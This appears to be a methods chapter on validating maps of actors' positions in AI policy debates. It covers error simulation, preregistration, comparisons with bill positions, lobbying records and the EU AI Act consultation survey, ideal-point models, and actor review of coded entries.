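So far, the analyst has drawn every map as if the codes were correct. The earlier comparison with hand-coded passages or a second coder gives an estimate of how often they are wrong, which the analyst can use to make many copies of the data with plausible corrections.

In the licensing example from the section on language models, the model coded 630 company statements as opposition, of which 150 actually expressed support. An opposition code therefore has a 24% chance of being wrong for a company statement, compared with 5% for a university statement. In each copy of the data, the computer changes each statement's code with a probability equal to its chance of being wrong. The analyst then rebuilds the map from each of, say, 1,000 copies and again counts how often each pair ends up together.

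The simulation starts from the recorded codes, so it should use the probability that a recorded code is wrong. The 30% error rate is instead the probability that the model miscoded a company statement that was actually supportive. Using the 30% rate would add new errors to data that already contain the old ones.

Coding errors can have a large effect on a single link. Suppose two companies each have one statement on licensing, and the model coded both as opposition. There is a 58% chance that both codes are right and a 6% chance that both are wrong, so the companies really agree in about 64% of cases. Two universities with the same codes agree in about 90% of cases. If the map shows a tight cluster of companies opposed to licensing, many of the cluster's links may therefore disappear in the simulated copies.

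Longer records are safer only if the errors are independent. If a model misreads a company's standard phrase, it will misread it in all twenty of the company's submissions. The simulation should then change all twenty codes together, or it will make the company's position look far more certain than it is.

If a study has two human coders and no agreed answers, the computer can pick one coder's answer at random for each passage. The map then reflects the coders' disagreements but not the mistakes they share. Peixoto notes that some inferential methods can include measurement error in the model itself. This avoids a separate simulation but is harder to explain to readers. The analyst can also combine the two checks by drawing one of the 36 procedures at random for each simulated copy.

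### Deciding in advance what would count against the camps

All these tests leave the analyst free to choose which result to emphasise. Preregistration limits that freedom. Before coding the main body of texts, the analyst deposits a plan in a public archive that records the date. For a map of positions, the plan should include the rule for choosing actors, the frozen codebook, one main procedure, the list of alternative procedures, and the shuffle test. The analyst can still depart from the plan for good reasons, such as an unexpected bill, but has to report the change and show the planned result too.

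Preregistration works less well here than in an experiment, because anyone who plans such a map already knows the famous actors and roughly what they say. Predicting that MIRI and an accelerationist will be in different groups tests very little. Predictions are a stronger test when they cover actors whose views the analyst doesn't know, such as the smaller firms and trade bodies that a sampling rule brings in.

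The plan should also state which results would count against the expected camps, as *Whose Safety?* does in its text. Silva and Oduro expected research on racial harm to stay out of the conferences where safety research appears, and wrote that this expectation would fail if such research rose there "alongside safety". Because the definitions put most research on race under ethics by construction, they also added measures that don't depend on those labels, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm.

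That is better than most maps, but the condition sets no numerical threshold. Race-focused ethics papers across all the conferences grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, while safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. The fourfold rise in race-focused papers could count as growth alongside safety or as a failure to keep up, depending on what one expected. Silva and Oduro point out that these papers remained at 5–7% of ethics research. Share of ethics research is a reasonable standard, but not the only one.

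For an expected split between companies and campaign groups, an analyst could commit to these conditions:

- More than 5% of the shuffled networks score as high as the real one.
- The block model returns a single group in most of its maps.
- The average company shares a group with campaign groups at least half as often as with other companies.

If any of them holds, the study reports that it did not find the expected camps. A study with few actors should also report the result of the planted-division check, so that readers can tell whether the debate has no camps or the study has too little data to reveal them.

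A public plan can still reflect one person's expectations, so independent teams are a further safeguard. The analyst can give two other teams the table of coded positions, with numbers in place of the actors' names, and ask each to decide how many groups there are. Ideally, one team expects to find the familiar camps and the other doubts that they exist. This tests only the grouping. To test the codebook and the choice of texts as well, the teams have to start from the same research question and collect their own data, which takes much more work. The comparison between Silva and Oduro's classification and Roytburg and Miller's was not planned this way, but it shows why a second team is useful, because the two classifications agreed fairly well about ethics and hardly at all about safety.

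The analyst should refer to the groups by number until their membership is settled. Someone who hasn't seen the members can then name each group from its answers alone. A name like "Opposes licensing, supports federal preemption" is clumsier than "pro-innovation", but a reader can check it against the table, and an organisation in the group can point to the answer it disputes.

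## Checking coded positions against bills and surveys

The checks so far all start from the coded texts, so a map can pass them all and still be wrong about an actor whose texts are vague or misleading. To detect such errors, the analyst needs an external criterion, meaning evidence of the actor's position that the coders did not use.

Some records of interest groups' positions come from the same texts the analyst is coding, so they can't serve as an independent check. MapLight, a US transparency organisation, collected over 130,000 positions that interest groups took on congressional bills. According to *The Multiplicity of Factions* (McAlister, Crosson and colleagues, 2023), MapLight's researchers took these positions from hearing testimony, press releases, news reports and open letters. If an analyst codes a company's press release and MapLight's entry is based on the same release, a match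 shows only that two readers interpreted it the same way. The analyst should check each record's source and set aside records that overlap with the coded texts.

Kim and colleagues made a more independent comparison because they took their positions from lobbying reports. Their codes agreed with MapLight's in 1,076 of 1,182 cases, or 91%. But about 80% of the MapLight positions they could link to lobbying reports were supportive. If the 1,182 cases had the same mix, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.72. That is good but less impressive than 91% agreement.

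### What each kind of evidence can show

| Criterion | What a match supports | Why a mismatch may not be a coding error |
|---|---|---|
| Position on a bill | The code fits what the actor does when it has a text to accept or reject | The bill combines several measures, or has changed |
| Lobbying and donations | The actor cares enough about the subject to spend money on it | Most US records don't show which side the actor took |
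| Survey answer | The actor gives the same view when someone else words the question | The survey question differs from the codebook's |
| Expert placement | The code fits the actor's reputation | The reputation is wrong or out of date |
| Actor's own correction | The actor accepts the entry | The actor wants to look better |

Lobbying reports are hard to use for checking positions on AI. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier describes one from late 2024 by a firm that Microsoft had paid $60,000. A single entry lists AI together with cloud computing, supply-chain security, privacy and government surveillance, so a reader can't tell which of these got most of the lobbyists' time. Searching for key terms didn't help much, because nearly all the filings that mentioned federal preemption concerned financial institutions.

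Spending is also a poor guide to public statements. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, identified 9,917 public stances by 836 large companies on nine issues, such as climate change and abortion. How often a company took a stance was only weakly related to how much it lobbied or donated. The link may be stronger for AI companies' stances on AI law, which is central to their business, because the issues in the study were mostly remote from the companies' business. Still, an analyst shouldn't discard a coded statement just because the company's spending doesn't seem to fit it.

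Researchers disagree about whether donations reveal positions on bills. Kim and colleagues compared scores based on bill positions with scores based on donations for 218 groups and found a correlation of only 0.191. Thieme (2017), in *Ideology and Extremism of Interest Groups*, found a strong correlation in three US states. The data may explain part of the difference, because lobbyists in Thieme's states declared their clients' positions, while Kim and colleagues used a model to infer about 70% of the positions from networks of lobbyists, bills and legislators. Until researchers resolve this disagreement, donations are too uncertain a standard for judging coded positions.

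Contacts between organisations and politicians raise a similar difficulty, because a lobbyist may meet a politician to change that politician's mind. *Discovering Lobby-Parliamentarian Alignments through NLP* matched lobby groups' position papers with speeches by members of the European Parliament. It had no list of true allies, so it compared the matches with retweets and disclosed meetings. That is still a reasonable indirect check across many pairs.

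Experts can fill gaps for well-known actors. They should answer the codebook's questions one at a time, without seeing the codes, and be free to say they don't know. Their agreement with the codes is only weak evidence that the codes are right if the coders could see the actors' names.

### One consultation, measured twice

In 2020 the European Commission asked the public about its plans for what became the AI Act. Respondents chose fixed answers in a questionnaire and could also submit written comments. Researchers have analysed both, which gives a rare chance to compare organisations' fixed answers with their comments.

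A team of political scientists used the fixed answers. Of 1,216 contributions, they set aside 460 that didn't identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, leaving 505 organisations. Each organisation could rate six possible harms, such as danger to safety and discrimination, and six legal requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight. The ratings ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The team averaged the harm ratings into a score for concern and the requirement ratings into a score for how strict the organisation wanted the law to be.

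| | Concern | Stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted a less demanding law, as the team had predicted, but their average answers were far above the midpoint of 3. A map that labelled these businesses opponents of regulation would contradict what they told the Commission.

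The team assumed that the debate has one main dimension, running from innovation to protection. It can't test that assumption with its data, because all twelve questions are about harms and safeguards. A company that wanted both strict oversight and large subsidies for AI research would look purely protective. The team checked each question separately and found about the same gap between business and the rest, so averaging didn't create the gap. Averaging could still hide differences between companies, for example if one wants liability rules but no duty to keep records and another wants the reverse.

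Fixed answers can also hide what a respondent means. One of the requirements was "clear liability and safety rules". A trade association for the computer and communications industry warned in its written comments that strict liability for AI would discourage innovation. An organisation with that view could honestly rate clear liability rules as very important, because it wants the law to make clear that developers are not strictly liable.

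Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied the written comments. They found 348 respondents with both a text and questionnaire answers. A language model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability, which is whether people can understand how an AI system reaches its results. Five runs gave almost identical scores, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores had very little to do with the same respondents' questionnaire answers:

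| Subject | Correlation between text and survey | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| Rights | 0.176 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Explainability | 0.097 | −0.01 to 0.20 |

The intervals are approximate and calculated from the sample size. Even at the highest correlation, the text scores account for only about 3% of the variation in the answers. The scores also failed to separate the subjects, since the text score for rights correlated almost as well with respondents' answers on explainability (0.162) as with their answers on rights. In a study of positions, the equivalent warning sign would be a licensing code that predicted actors' survey answers on liability as well as it predicted their answers on licensing.

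### Why the texts and the answers differ

The most convincing explanation is that the two procedures measured different things. The prompt had the model judge whether a text talks about safety risks, and a score of 0 could mean either no concern or no mention, so the text score is close to a measure of salience. Survey respondents instead rated how important the danger was. A migrants' rights group that rated every harm as very important but wrote only about policing and border control would score 5 for safety in the survey and 0 in the text, and both scores would be correct under their own coding rules.

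Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also tried a revised prompt that included worked examples and asked the model to predict the respondent's survey answers. The correlations stayed between 0.046 and 0.163, and the researchers concluded that the prompt wasn't the underlying problem. They may be right, but this test doesn't rule out the first explanation, because the model still had to score a subject 0 if the text didn't mention it and 5 if it was the text's central theme. A cleaner test would leave the score blank when a text doesn't mention the subject and compare only the remaining scores.

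Another explanation is that organisations adjust what they write to their audience. Regulators, customers, investors and members may all read a trade association's comment, and stressing the risks of AI can make an industry look responsible. However, respondents sent their questionnaire answers to the same Commission, which published them along with the texts. If audience matters here, it is probably because prose allows more room for emphasis than tick boxes do.

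The main evidence for this reading is that business associations showed more concern in their texts than in the survey, by 1.00 in standardised units, while public authorities showed less, by 0.70. Standardised scores compare each respondent with the others, so the gap doesn't mean that the associations expressed alarm in their texts. An association would have a gap of +1.0 if it scored 0.8 below average in the survey and only 0.2 above average in its text.

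Some of this gap would appear even if the text scores were meaningless. If the model had scored the texts at random, every type of organisation would average about zero on the text measure, and its gap would be its survey score with the sign reversed. Business was below average in the survey, so its gap would be positive. But the political scientists found individual companies slightly less concerned than business associations, so random text scores should have given companies the larger gap, and theirs was only 0.24. The associations' texts therefore do seem to discuss risk more. The associations may be trying to reassure the public, or they may just write longer comments that address every heading in the Commission's paper. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also don't treat the gap as proof of strategy.

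The survey answers may also have varied too little. The 505 organisations' average concern was 4.3 out of 5, and when most respondents choose 4 or 5, even an excellent text measure has little variation to match. A standard correction gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of texts × reliability of survey).

If crowding had reduced the reliability of the survey answers to 0.3, and the text scores were perfectly reliable, the correlations would rise to 0.05 for safety, 0.32 for rights and 0.18 for explainability. Crowding could therefore be hiding a moderate link for rights but not for safety. These figures are only a guide, because the formula assumes random error and crowding at the top of a scale is not random.

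Batzdorfer and Santagiustina treat neither source as the truth, because a survey's wording and format also shape its answers. The right standard depends on the claim. The texts can support a claim that business associations *emphasise* the risks of AI, but a claim that they *want* strict rules needs evidence about rules, which neither concern score provides. A fairer comparison would code the comments on a measure that the questionnaire also covered, such as mandatory human oversight, and compare the two answers for each organisation.

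An analyst who finds a poor match will be tempted to rewrite the prompt until the match improves, which tunes the coder to reproduce the survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina recommend reserving some respondents for the final test only. They add that a good result on those respondents would show only that the match holds for new cases. The survey could still be measuring the wrong thing.

### Ideal points from positions on bills

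A position on a bill is more definite than a rating of importance, since the actor has accepted or rejected a particular text. With enough such positions, an analyst can estimate ideal points without scaling any prose. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2020) did this in *Polarized Pluralism* for over 2,600 interest groups and 950 members of Congress. They placed both on a common scale by analysing the groups' positions on bills together with the members' votes on the same bills.

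The model assumes that an actor compares a bill with the law as it stands and prefers whichever is closer to its own ideal point. McAlister and colleagues give the formula for several dimensions. With one dimension, it becomes

*P*(support) = *F*[2(*b* − *q*)(*x* − *m*)/σ²], where *m* = (*b* + *q*)/2.

Here *x* is the actor's ideal point, *b* is the bill's position, *q* is the position of existing law, and *m* is the midpoint between *b* and *q*. An actor at *m* is equally likely to support or oppose the bill. σ² represents everything else that affects the choice, and *F* turns the result into a probability.

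Suppose the scale runs from no regulation to strict control, with existing law at 0. A bill starts at 0.8, and legislators then weaken it to 0.4. With σ² = 0.5 and the logistic function from the previous scaling model as *F*, the chances of support are:

| Actor's ideal point | Original bill | Weakened bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 5% | 25% |

The actor at 0.3 will probably oppose the first version of the bill and support the second, even though its preferences have not changed. The analyst should therefore treat each version as a separate item, as with Anthropic's letters on SB 1047, although this leaves fewer positions on each item.

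Votes alone give a distorted picture because legislative leaders decide which bills get a vote. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz note in a later paper that interest groups take positions when a bill is introduced, so their positions cover many bills that die in committee. About 88% of the bills in the MapLight data died in committee. Thieme used an even more direct source, the declarations that lobbyists file in Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin. These states record organisations' positions whether or not a bill reaches the floor, as Thieme notes in *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*.

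Estimating ideal points leaves open how much each actor should count. Crosson and colleagues found little conservative skew when they weighted all groups equally, but a clear one when they weighted groups by campaign contributions and lobbying expenditure. A map of the AI debate could likewise look balanced or lopsided depending on whether a trillion-dollar company gets the same size dot as a charity with three employees.

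### Why this is harder for AI

Few AI bills have drawn positions from many of the same actors. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a scan of 82,967 bills from the 114th to the 119th Congress. Only 558 had titles that matched its search for AI, and 14 of those became law. Ideal-point models need bills on which many actors took positions, and actors that took positions on many bills. Kim and colleagues required at least ten positions per bill and per group, which cut their data from 12,032 groups to 1,796 and from 42,475 bills to 2,020. McAlister and colleagues required 15 positions and kept 820 groups. Both thresholds would exclude a safety organisation that was founded in 2023 and has taken sides on four bills.

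A dataset's coverage also depends on who collected it. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020) warn in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org* that MapLight's research process affected which positions it recorded. A position on a famous bill is easier to find than one on an obscure amendment, even if the amendment matters more to the actor.

Actors can also choose not to take a side. UHERO, an economic research organisation at the University of Hawaii, reports that some organisations, including major corporations and trade associations, file "comments" nearly every time instead of supporting or opposing a bill, possibly to influence it without committing themselves. Hall and colleagues found far more neutral positions in lobbying records than in public testimony, and suggest that lobbying under a neutral label lets a group obscure its view. They also coded "support with amendments" as "support",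 so their data don't show the conditional positions that matter most in negotiations.

An actor's silence biases the estimates if it depends on which side the actor would take. Suppose a company favours five AI bills and opposes five others, but speaks publicly about only one of those it opposes. The data then contain five positions for and one against, so the model places the company among the supporters of regulation. The model treats the missing positions as if they resembled the recorded ones. Adding more bills of the same kind won't correct the error.

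AI laws can also divide actors who usually agree. McAlister and colleagues let the data determine the number of dimensions and found five. One separates industry from individual rights, and groups' positions on privacy, cybersecurity and online piracy bills depend heavily on it. The American Civil Liberties Union is close to the conservative Heritage Foundation on this dimension, and the US Chamber of Commerce is at the other end. A group's general left-right score would therefore be a poor check on its coded position on facial recognition or AI liability, because even a correct code could correlate poorly with that score.

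A group's position on a bill may also reflect its party alliances. In Grossmann's podcast interview *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, Jesse Crosson describes interest groups that increasingly take positions outside their own field to help unite a party's coalition. If a union backs an AI bill mainly as a favour to its allies, the position is real, but the analyst can't infer much from it about what the union wants from AI law.

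The model also misplaces actors who reject a bill for being too weak. In the example above, an actor at 1.0 should support the weakened bill because it is closer to 1.0 than existing law is. But an organisation that wants a halt to frontier training may oppose the bill because it fears that a weak law would reduce the pressure on legislators. In the model, this opposition either counts as noise or moves the organisation's estimated position towards those of companies that oppose the bill for being too strict. Recording whether each opponent considers the bill too weak or too strict would distinguish the two groups, but a standard ideal-point model cannot use that information.

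For these reasons, positions on AI bills are more useful one bill at a time than as the raw material for a scale.

### Predicting positions on a new bill

A good way to use a bill is to code actors' texts before it exists, then check whether the codes predict the actors' positions on it. That way, nobody can adjust the codes to fit the result, and coders can't be influenced by knowing who supports or opposes the bill.

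1. Freeze the codes for each actor and question before the bill is published. Many groups announce a position on the day of introduction, so waiting for the bill is too late. Deposit the file with the preregistered plan.
2. When the text appears, have someone who hasn't seen the codes list which of the codebook's measures it contains. If it combines testing and liability, a rule written beforehand has to turn the two codes into one prediction. For example, the study could predict support if an actor favours every measure in the bill, opposition if it opposes every one, and make no prediction otherwise.
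3. Have another person collect the positions that actors take on the bill, with the version and date of each, and without seeing the predictions.
4. Continue until the bill passes or fails. Kim and colleagues found that opposition to bills that were eventually vetoed rose sharply after the bills had passed the floor, so an early count would contain too few opponents.
5. Compare the predictions with the positions and with simpler guesses.

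The last step matters because guesses can often be right. In Kim and colleagues' data, 88% of the positions for or against were supportive, so the first baseline is to guess support every time. A second baseline uses only the type of actor, such as predicting that companies will oppose the bill and campaign groups will support it. For a third, people who follow the debate, or a language model, predict each position from the actor's name. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) applied a comparable standard in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*. Their scores for US senators on gun control and abortion predicted votes and interest-group ratings better than general ideology did alone.

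Here are invented results for 40 actors, of whom 30 take a side on a licensing bill, 20 for it and 10 against:

| Prediction | Correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Everyone supports the bill | 20 |
| Type of actor | 24 |
| Coded texts | 27 |

Predictions from the codes produce three errors, compared with six from the actor's type alone. But if the codes were right about five actors that the type rule got wrong, and wrong about two that it got right, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 45% of the time if the two methods were equally good. If the same pattern held across five bills, giving 25 actors to 10, the figure would fall to about 2%. That calculation treats each prediction as independent, so it overstates the evidence when the same actors appear every time. Showing that a good set of codes improves on the type rule therefore takes several bills, though one can be enough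 to reveal a very bad set.

Coders should examine the wrong predictions more closely than the total. If the coder misread a passage, similar passages by other actors may be miscoded too. If the actor supports licensing but opposed this bill because of an unrelated clause, the error is in the rule that turned codes into predictions. The actor may also have changed its mind, so that the old code was right for its date. Someone who doesn't know which predictions failed should reread the texts behind a mix of failures and successes, since a person who rereads only the failures will usually find some ambiguity to blame.

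The test covers only actors who took a side, so the study should also report how it had coded the other ten. If eight of them were coded as opponents, they may be keeping quiet about their opposition, or the coders may have read opposition into vague texts. Comparing the codes with positions on the bill can't show which explanation is right, but readers should know that a quarter of the coded positions remain untested.

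Running the same test on an old bill is quicker but less convincing, because coders may remember who fought it. If a language model does the coding, its training data may include the outcome, even if every text it codes predates the bill. In that case, the bill should be newer than the model's training data.

### Letting actors correct their entries

Before publication, the analyst can send each actor its own row of the data, with the questions, the codes, the dates and the sentences that support the codes, and ask it to identify errors. It is better to leave out the map and the group names, because an actor that sees itself placed among the "opponents of licensing" may object to being grouped with the others rather than check whether the coder read its letter correctly.

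If an actor points to an overlooked paragraph or an earlier statement, anyone can check that evidence. If it replies only "we have always supported sensible rules", it has given no such evidence, but the analyst can add the reply as a new row with its own date. The analyst should change the earlier code only if the earlier text supports the change.

Suppose companies ask for 15 changes to their codes, and 12 of them would turn *oppose* into *mixed*. The coders may have read the companies too harshly, or the companies may want to look more moderate than they do in their letters. To find out, the analyst can mask the disputed passages, mix them with undisputed ones, and give them to a coder who hasn't worked on the project. If that coder also chooses *mixed* for most of the disputed passages, the original codes were probably too harsh.

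An actor that doesn't reply may still disagree with its entry. A large company has staff to contest an entry, while a small charity may never open the email, so corrections can make large actors' rows more accurate, or more flattering, than everyone else's. The published data should show who replied, which changes they requested and which the analyst accepted.
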